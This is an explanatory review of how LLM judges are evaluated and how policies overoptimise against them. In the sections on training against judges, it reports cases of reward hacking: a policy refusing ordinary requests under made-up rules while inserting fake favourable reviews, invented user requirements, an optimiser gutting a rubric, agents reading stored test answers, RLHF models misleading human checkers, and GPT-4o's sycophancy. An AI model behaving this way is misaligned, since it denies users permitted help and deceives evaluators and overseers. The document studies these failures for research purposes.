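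That 86% has an innocent explanation. A model that got a problem wrong may simply be unable to tell which solution is right, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference

$$P(\text{votes for its own wrong answer})-P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

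with the same correct answer as the opponent each time. The team reran four earlier studies with this control. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that those studies had measured remained, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

Results vary a good deal around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4, by contrast, favoured other models' weaker news summaries over its own. Most of the judges in these reruns date from 2024 or earlier.

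Newer judges still show some self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge answered yes or no to individual criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas. The measure was a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{share of failed criteria that the judge passes in its own answers}}{\text{share of failed criteria that it passes in unrelated models' answers}}$$

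A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is lenient with everyone still gets 1. On instructions that software could check, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, though only two of these were statistically significant. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its mistakes affected few verdicts. Comparing only answers that were about equally hard to judge lowered the ratio to between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty groups that had data for GPT-5.

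On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 when acting as judge, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The two Llama 4 judges did not tend to favor themselves. HealthBench has no answer key for its criteria, so these increases are measured against a majority vote of five other models or close relatives of the judges. Even so, a few points can decide the ranking of closely matched models.

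The remedy for a judge's error depends on the cause. Using a judge from another company can remove self-preference, but it won't help if the new judge can't solve the problem either. In that case, the judge needs a reference answer.

### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its answers. Developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones, and may then use the same strong model, or a related one, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting inflation of the scores preference leakage.

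In the preference leakage study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a student model was trained on each set of answers, and the three teacher models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval 2.0. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair.

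| Teachers who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were fair, because the score measures how much two judges disagree. If both favoured the same features to the same degree, the bias would cancel out. Distinguishing a shared bias from no bias would require human votes on the same answers.

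Leakage weakened as the judge and the teacher became less related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the same two families, and to 2.8% when they were older ones. It also depended on the training method. Students trained only with DPO, to prefer the answers their teacher had ranked higher, had a leakage score of 5.2%. For students trained on a mixture of data, leakage grew with the share that came from the teacher, and there was no safe threshold.

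The judges were poor at identifying their own students' work, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced the score less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

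Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. The most effective remedy that Li and colleagues tried used a separate set of examples to estimate the judge's bias and adjust its verdicts, which reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Outsiders often can't identify an unrelated judge to use instead, because most developers don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

### Swapping the order

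Arena-Hard-Auto corrects for position bias by judging each pair in both orders and putting both verdicts into its regression. Chen and colleagues instead merge the two verdicts into one. If the verdicts agree, they keep that verdict. If only one is a tie, they use the other, and if the winners differ, they record a tie.

If each pair of answers is judged in both orders and inconsistent verdicts count as ties, a judge that always picks the first answer would produce only ties, so neither model would benefit from its place in the prompt. But swapping the order can't show which answer the judge would have preferred without the position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. On a benchmark of closely matched models, many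 of those cases would count as ties.

The merged verdicts can also contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, recorded disagreements as ties and then checked small sets of answers for contradictions. One kind is a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More often, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, 15.2% of the sets contained a contradiction. Using the judge's underlying probabilities to break ties reduced this to 4.4%.

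Consistency isn't accuracy, however. A judge that prefers the longer answer in both orders passes the swap test every time.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

AlpacaEval's length control estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For one model compared with a fixed baseline, its regression on the judge's verdicts has this form:

$$P(\text{model wins on prompt }x)=\sigma\!\left(a+b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L_x}{s}+c\,d_x\right)$$

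Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient $b$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, $d_x$, which may affect the two models differently. AlpacaEval calculates the length-controlled win rate by dropping the length term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

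Suppose a model has no real advantage, so that $a$ and $c$ are zero, but its answers are usually about one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If $b$ is 0.8, the judge will prefer its answers about 65% of the time. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 50%.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), correcting for answer length raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction generally moved proprietary models up, which suggests that some developers of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. But human voters can favour longer answers too, so a closer match to Chatbot Arena doesn't mean that length no longer matters.

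The regression can separate length from quality only if a model's answers vary enough in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that every model needs some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression can't distinguish $a$ from $b$. The correction can also remove some of the advantage an answer deserves, such as when it is longer because it includes a necessary warning.

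Style control applies the same idea to formatting. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry regression for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then ranks the models by their scores with the effects of those differences removed. It can adjust only for features that software can count, so sarcasm, flattery, a confident tone and any resemblance to the judge's own phrasing can still affect the scores.

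Another approach is to train the judge to ignore such features. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers whose order, length or formatting had been altered without changing the meaning. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. A version trained without the stage that targeted these biases still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the training.

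### Using several judges

A panel of judges from different companies can dilute any one judge's favouritism. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models did better than a single large judge, favoured its own members' families less, and cost less than a seventh as much. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than adding different families.

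A panel's final score also depends on how it combines its judges' scores. Suppose four judges give an answer 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10, and a fifth refuses to engage with the topic and gives it 1. The mean is 5.4, lower than any of the other four scores, while the median is 6. *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) proves that a single judge with a consistent fault can bias an average however large the panel is, and recommends replacing the average with an estimator that resists extreme scores.

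A median or majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share, and shared errors are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a cheaper, specialised judge had made on HealthBench. Three LLM judges from different developers repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. A shared bias toward style would also survive the vote. In the 2024 experiment, style scores tracked overall scores almost perfectly for all four judges, so a panel of those four would have shown the same pattern.

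## What happens when a model is optimised against a judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a developer also uses its scores as the reward for training. A judge that prefers a polished style will misplace some models on a leaderboard, but training a model on its scores will also make the model's answers more and more polished, whether or not that helps readers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

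### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Choosing the responses that a judge scores highest favours overrated responses as well as good ones, just as publishing the best of many leaderboard variants favours lucky variants. New votes correct for luck, but an LLM judge tends to keep overrating the same kinds of answer, and a policy can learn to produce them.

In an invented example, a judge ranks responses perfectly except for one in every 1,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. A test on ordinary responses would rarely expose this fault. A developer then uses best-of-n sampling, which means having a model write $n$ responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. With 10 responses, the chance that a worthless one wins is 1%. With 100 it is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. Choosing among a few responses therefore improves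 the answers, because the highest score usually goes to the best one, but choosing among thousands usually selects a worthless response.

Reinforcement learning leads to the same result in a different way. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a response that starts out rare can become common. Wang and colleagues add that when a response is unlike those the evaluator learned from, its score depends mostly on surface features.

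*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case where the optimiser was not a model in training but a language model that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions, aiming to bring the judge's ratings of computer code closer to those of human experts. The judge's ratings were off by an average of 0.96 points on a five-point scale. The optimiser then replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the surrounding software recorded a default of 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the measured error fell to 0.92, and the system adopted the change.

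### The rise and fall of quality

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need a second evaluator that the policy is not optimised against. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model instead of people as this evaluator. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against those models. As optimisation went on, the policies' scores from the fixed reward model rose and then fell.

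The team measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by KL divergence, the quantity that the penalty term in RLHF limits. The curves use its square root, $d$. Moving a bell curve by one standard deviation costs 0.5 units of KL divergence and moving it by two costs 2, so the square root is proportional to the distance moved. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

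where $R$ is the improvement in the reference score. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in earlier formulas, sets how quickly the judge's errors erode the gain.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ depends only on $n$, the number of responses. The table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, chosen for illustration.

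| Responses per prompt (approximate) | $d$ | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The score used for selection rises in every row because the best of a larger sample is expected to score higher. Quality peaks when the answer is chosen from 147 responses. By 22,000 responses, it has lost a quarter of its gain, and the answers are no better than those chosen from six.

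The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. It peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and at twice that distance the policy keeps 61% of its greatest improvement, whereas best-of-n sampling has lost all of its improvement at twice its own peak distance. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that, as KL divergence increases, reinforcement learning improves and overoptimises a policy more slowly than best-of-n sampling does. They also found that larger policies performed better overall and gained less from training, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

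The second formula also describes DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference and found that the formula fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

A developer can't use these curves to calculate a safe stopping point in advance. The constants depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for the effect of data.

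### Judges that reason before they score

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score, and they usually do better on tests of judging. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these judges are also better to train against.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference evaluator. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these examples to train judges from the open Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference evaluator's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Each judge supplied the reward for training small policies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The reference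 evaluator then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge became overoptimised. Most of them received the judge's top score of 9, while their scores from the reference evaluator fell. With larger judges, the reference evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the largest judge a rubric that the reference evaluator had written for each prompt raised the agreement between the two from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The policies still exploited that judge.

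When policies were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference evaluator's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. But a Llama policy had stopped helping users. In all 100 responses the researchers inspected, it refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule against it, and added text posing as a favourable review of the refusal. When a user asked for a short essay on good habits, the policy refused and the reference evaluator gave the refusal a 9. The judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score, and adding warnings about this particular pattern didn't help.

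The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had not been used in training. On the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto's second version, GPT-4.1 gave the policy a win rate of 89.6% over the baseline, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put the policy, a small Llama model from 2024, above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored much lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

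Automatic benchmarks had already shown a cruder form of this weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted constant answers that ignored the prompt and scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, higher than any real model at the time.

Policies built on the other two base models scored much lower on Arena-Hard-Auto, so this outcome isn't inevitable. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another company lacks. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because its results were easier to reproduce.

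An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted these results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference evaluator slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9), yet training against them produced very different policies. Training against a judge that wrote about 43 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per response led to worse overoptimisation than training against one that wrote 200. On average, policies from both judges scored lower with the reference evaluator than those from a judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

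### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their data came from Reddit, where people post stories in reply to a prompt and other users vote on them. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two stories had more votes, and used it as the reference evaluator. It was right 79% of the time and, unlike gpt-oss-120b in the other study, gave its verdicts without written reasoning.

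The team trained two kinds of smaller judge on the reference evaluator's verdicts. Answer-only judges learned to give the verdict directly. Thinking judges wrote some reasoning first and received a reward whenever their verdict was correct. To train a policy, the team had it write two stories for each prompt, let the judge choose one, applied a DPO update and repeated these steps with new stories.

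At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did. But when judges of the same size were compared, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. The exception involved the smallest policy, and the difference there could easily have been chance. The average gap over all eight settings was 126 Elo points, which usually corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five settings.

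A thinking judge trained for 250 steps produced a better policy than the same judge trained for 300 steps, even though its verdicts were correct less often (79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3%). Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling 130 points on average from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 points for those trained with answer-only judges.

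A high rating from this reference evaluator did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only policy's story 52.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. So the advantage may exist only in the original reference evaluator's ratings, and no person rated the stories.

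### Why the two studies seem to conflict

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference evaluator | Reasons before scoring | Gives a verdict without reasoning |
| How reasoning judges learned | Imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning, then earned rewards for accurate scores | Earned rewards for correct verdicts |
| Task | Many kinds of request | Creative writing |
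| Judge's output | A score from 0 to 9, or a choice between two responses | A choice between two responses |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Judges whose policies the reference evaluator rated higher | Reasoning | Non-reasoning, in seven of eight settings |

Differences in how the judges learned to reason explain much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues also trained some reasoning judges by reward alone, without showing them the reference evaluator's reasoning, which is close to what Raychev and colleagues did. Policies exploited these judges much as they had exploited the non-reasoning ones. So neither study found that reasoning made a judge safer to train against when the judge had learned only from whether its verdicts were correct. This does not explain why the thinking judges in Raychev and colleagues' study did worse than the answer-only ones.

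The reference evaluators may explain that, because in each study the more successful judges worked the same way as the reference evaluator, with written reasoning in one study and without it in the other. A judge that resembles the reference evaluator probably shares some of its blind spots, and a policy that exploits a shared blind spot will score well with both. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' study are a clear example. Raychev and colleagues suggest that something similar could have favoured their answer-only judges, but they didn't test it. If they are right, their ranking partly measures resemblance to the reference evaluator and might not hold with human raters.

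Training length could also matter. In Liu and colleagues' study, the steep rise came after step 700. Raychev and colleagues' main runs had ended by then, although the two teams' steps aren't the same size. The format of the verdict is a less likely cause, because reasoning judges also did better in Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment with pairs. Researchers could settle most of this in a single experiment by training both kinds of judge with both methods and asking people to rate the resulting policies.

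### What people make of the trained models

Training against a judge can also produce a model that people like better. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 800 steps on a reward with up to three parts. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt before training. During training, another language model marked each response against the rubric and also gave it an overall score out of ten. If a prompt set requirements that software could check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, a program checked them.

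Three people then compared 150 pairs of responses, one from the original model and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained model's response in 50.7% of pairs and the original's in 8.7%, and the remaining 40.7% counted as ties. A panel of four LLM judges preferred the trained model's response in 63.3% of pairs and the original's in 13.3%. People and judges differed mainly in how often they tied. Among pairs with a winner, people chose the trained model 85% of the time and the judges chose it 83% of the time, so there is no sign that the judges were wrong about whether the responses had improved or worsened.

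This is useful evidence that people can agree with a judge about a trained model, but it comes from an easy case. The raters were three non-experts recruited internally. The original model was weak, scoring 2.7% on the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, and training raised that only to 4.1%, so it still had plenty of room for real improvement. The 800-step run may have ended while quality was still rising.

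A model can also learn to exploit human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. Hiding which model wrote which answer, as Weng and colleagues did, doesn't protect against this, and raters also need the time and knowledge to check the answers.

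### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

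The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in a follow-up post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

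OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report in a machine-learning newsletter, says the automated evaluations missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had asked its expert testers to look at tone and style but hadn't explicitly mentioned sycophancy. Some of them said the model seemed slightly "off", but a sample of users liked it in trials, and those results persuaded OpenAI to release it. The trials were a poor check because they measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward had been raising. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' unease, which was better evidence.

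This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, made after the fact, and it doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes in the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer its training and system prompts explicitly away from sycophancy. It also conceded that a single default personality can't capture every preference of so many users across every culture.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

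The standard defence against overoptimisation in RLHF is a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether the change makes responses better or worse. If a worthless response and an excellent one get the same score, both become more likely by the same factor.

Suppose a trick appears in one response out of 1,000 and the judge scores it one point above everything else. If the penalty strength is 0.5, the trick's share of responses rises to 0.7%. At 0.2 it rises to 13%, and at 0.1 it reaches 96%. A penalty strong enough to keep the trick rare would also hold back an equally rare but excellent kind of answer.

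Experiments have found little benefit from the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' study, it raised the training reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the reference score. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at all of them. Raychev and colleagues tested five strengths in DPO, and the weakest produced the highest peak rating from the reference evaluator, probably because their policies were still improving and stronger penalties only held them back.

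Early stopping has the same purpose and the same difficulty, because the best step to stop at varies from run to run. With one of Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320. A developer who watches only the judge's score won't see the peak.

Correcting a known bias in the reward doesn't eliminate overoptimisation either. When the 2024 study of DPO added a correction for length, the policies still overoptimised, and the correction may have made the problem worse.

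### Finding and correcting the judge's errors

Another approach is to look for the judge's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them, have people label those comparisons, and retrain the judge. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trained five preference models on different parts of a dataset and found that disagreement between them was a fairly good sign of error. Their average prediction matched that of a reference model 92% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most closely, but only 59% of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most.

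The team then trained two language models against each other. The first wrote a response to a prompt, and the second wrote an alternative to make the five preference models disagree about which was better. The first model learned to write responses that reduced this disagreement. After training, 9.6% of the pairs they produced were errors that the disagreement test flagged and the reference model confirmed, up from 4.4% for untrained models.

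The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because human labels cost far more than generated text. The test flagged about 34% of the trained models' pairs and 10% of the untrained models' pairs. Roughly 30% of the flagged pairs were therefore real errors after training, compared with 44% before. Someone who could afford to label only 100 flagged pairs would have found more errors with the untrained models, although the trained models might have produced errors that are more useful for retraining.

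Formenti and colleagues leave open whether correcting such errors makes an evaluator harder to exploit. Their method also can't detect a mistake that all five models make. Wang and colleagues warn that when a judge and a policy adapt to each other over many rounds, they may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Software checks are harder to exploit than a judge, within the narrow range of things they can test. Weng and colleagues tested their reward on 100 prompts with countable requirements. It ranked a response that met fewer requirements above one that met more in 14.8% of cases without the software checks, and in 3.1% with them. Wahi lets a failed check overrule the judge's approval, and plants test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one of Wahi's earlier systems, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored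 answers, when their true rate was 68%.

### Judges kept out of training

A developer can also keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the result. This held-out judge can detect a policy that exploits faults peculiar to the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges, falling scores from the reference evaluator revealed the problem. But the refusals misled both the reference evaluator and GPT-4.1, so no score revealed them, and the researchers found them by reading the responses.

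A fall in a held-out judge's score is good evidence of overoptimisation, but a rise is only weak evidence of improvement. A held-out judge also becomes less independent with use. If a developer saves 50 versions of a policy during training and keeps the one the held-out judge scores highest, the selection also favours versions that benefit from that judge's mistakes. Fresh ratings from people after training don't share those mistakes, provided the people can tell a convincing answer from a correct one.

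## Checking a judge's verdicts against human ratings

The usual argument for an LLM judge is that it agrees with people who rated the same responses. "Agrees" can have at least three meanings here:

- The judge and a person give the same verdict on the same item.
- The judge puts the models in the same order as people do.
- The judge matches a group of raters at least as well as one more rater would.

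A judge that agrees with people on more individual comparisons can still be worse at ranking models. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55 of 100 comparisons. One judge disagrees with them on 30 comparisons, 15 in each direction, so it still gives A 55 wins. Another disagrees on only 10, but always in B's favour, so it gives A 45 wins and reverses the ranking. The first judge would be better for a leaderboard, even though it disagrees with people three times as often. A developer who wants training labels for individual responses would prefer the second.

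### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 95% of responses are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with an accurate rater 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement. The judge that calls everything safe gets 0, because its observed and chance agreement are both 95%.

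In this invented example, a person and a judge compare 100 pairs of responses, and the judge never declares a tie.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Person picks B | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Person calls a tie | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 34 + 34 = 68 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 for A plus 0.4 × 0.5 for B, or 40%. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.47.

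### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues used kappa in the largest comparison of judges so far. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Items | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred, with ties | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
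| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which response was chosen over the other | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

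Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the average gap in kappa between neighbouring judges was 0.006, while the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.015, so the middle of that ranking could easily change with a new sample of comparisons. But noise can't explain Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench, where the best judge scored 0.88. A judge can match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

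The team turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer models to make the judges comparable, so these figures may not reflect how those models perform in normal use.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, and say that a judge reporting 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three labels. An observed agreement of 85% then gives

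$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.333}{1-0.333}=0.775$$

The team's raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas its kappa uses all three labels. In the invented example, leaving out the 20 ties means the judge agrees with the person on 68 of 80 pairs, or 85%. Kappa with the ties included is 0.47, so the gap is 38 points, almost exactly the average that the team reports. If both measures left out the ties, kappa would be 0.70 and the gap only 15 points.

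The other two benchmarks allow a further check. When both measures cover the same verdicts, subtracting kappa from raw agreement gives

$$p_o-\kappa=(1-p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With two equally common labels, the gap equals the share of items on which the raters disagree. With three, it is half that share.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap that chance would explain | Average gap reported |
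|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 8 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, whose labels include no ties, the correction for chance explains nearly all of the gap. On MT-Bench it explains less than a quarter, or less than half if the ties are dropped, which raises chance agreement to 50%. Most of the gap on MT-Bench comes from how ties are treated. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, though the paper also argues that MT-Bench's balanced labels raise it. Two raters who use three labels equally often agree by chance a third of the time, which is less often than two raters who both favour the same label.

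A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third means that judges and people agree on about 65% of comparisons when ties count. Zheng and colleagues found 66% for GPT-4 in 2023. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts on a sample of MT-Bench also agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 (in a version for more than two raters). So the 85% figure does overstate how often the judges agree with people, because it leaves out the comparisons that people found too close to call. But a kappa near 0.48 is about what one expert achieves with another, so it isn't evidence that the judges are unusually poor.

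### Repeatable but biased

Test–retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it evaluates the same items again. A reliable judge can still be biased, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, at 0.992, but it had the worst position bias, at 0.192, meaning one position won about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

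These reliability figures also depend on the judge's temperature setting. The team ran every judge at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next word. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) also found, in a small experiment, that judges can be repeatable without being accurate. Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 answers three times each. They gave identical scores all three times for 92% and 97% of the answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.34 and 0.28 with the average of nine human raters. The answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact correlations may not apply to judges of modern chatbots.

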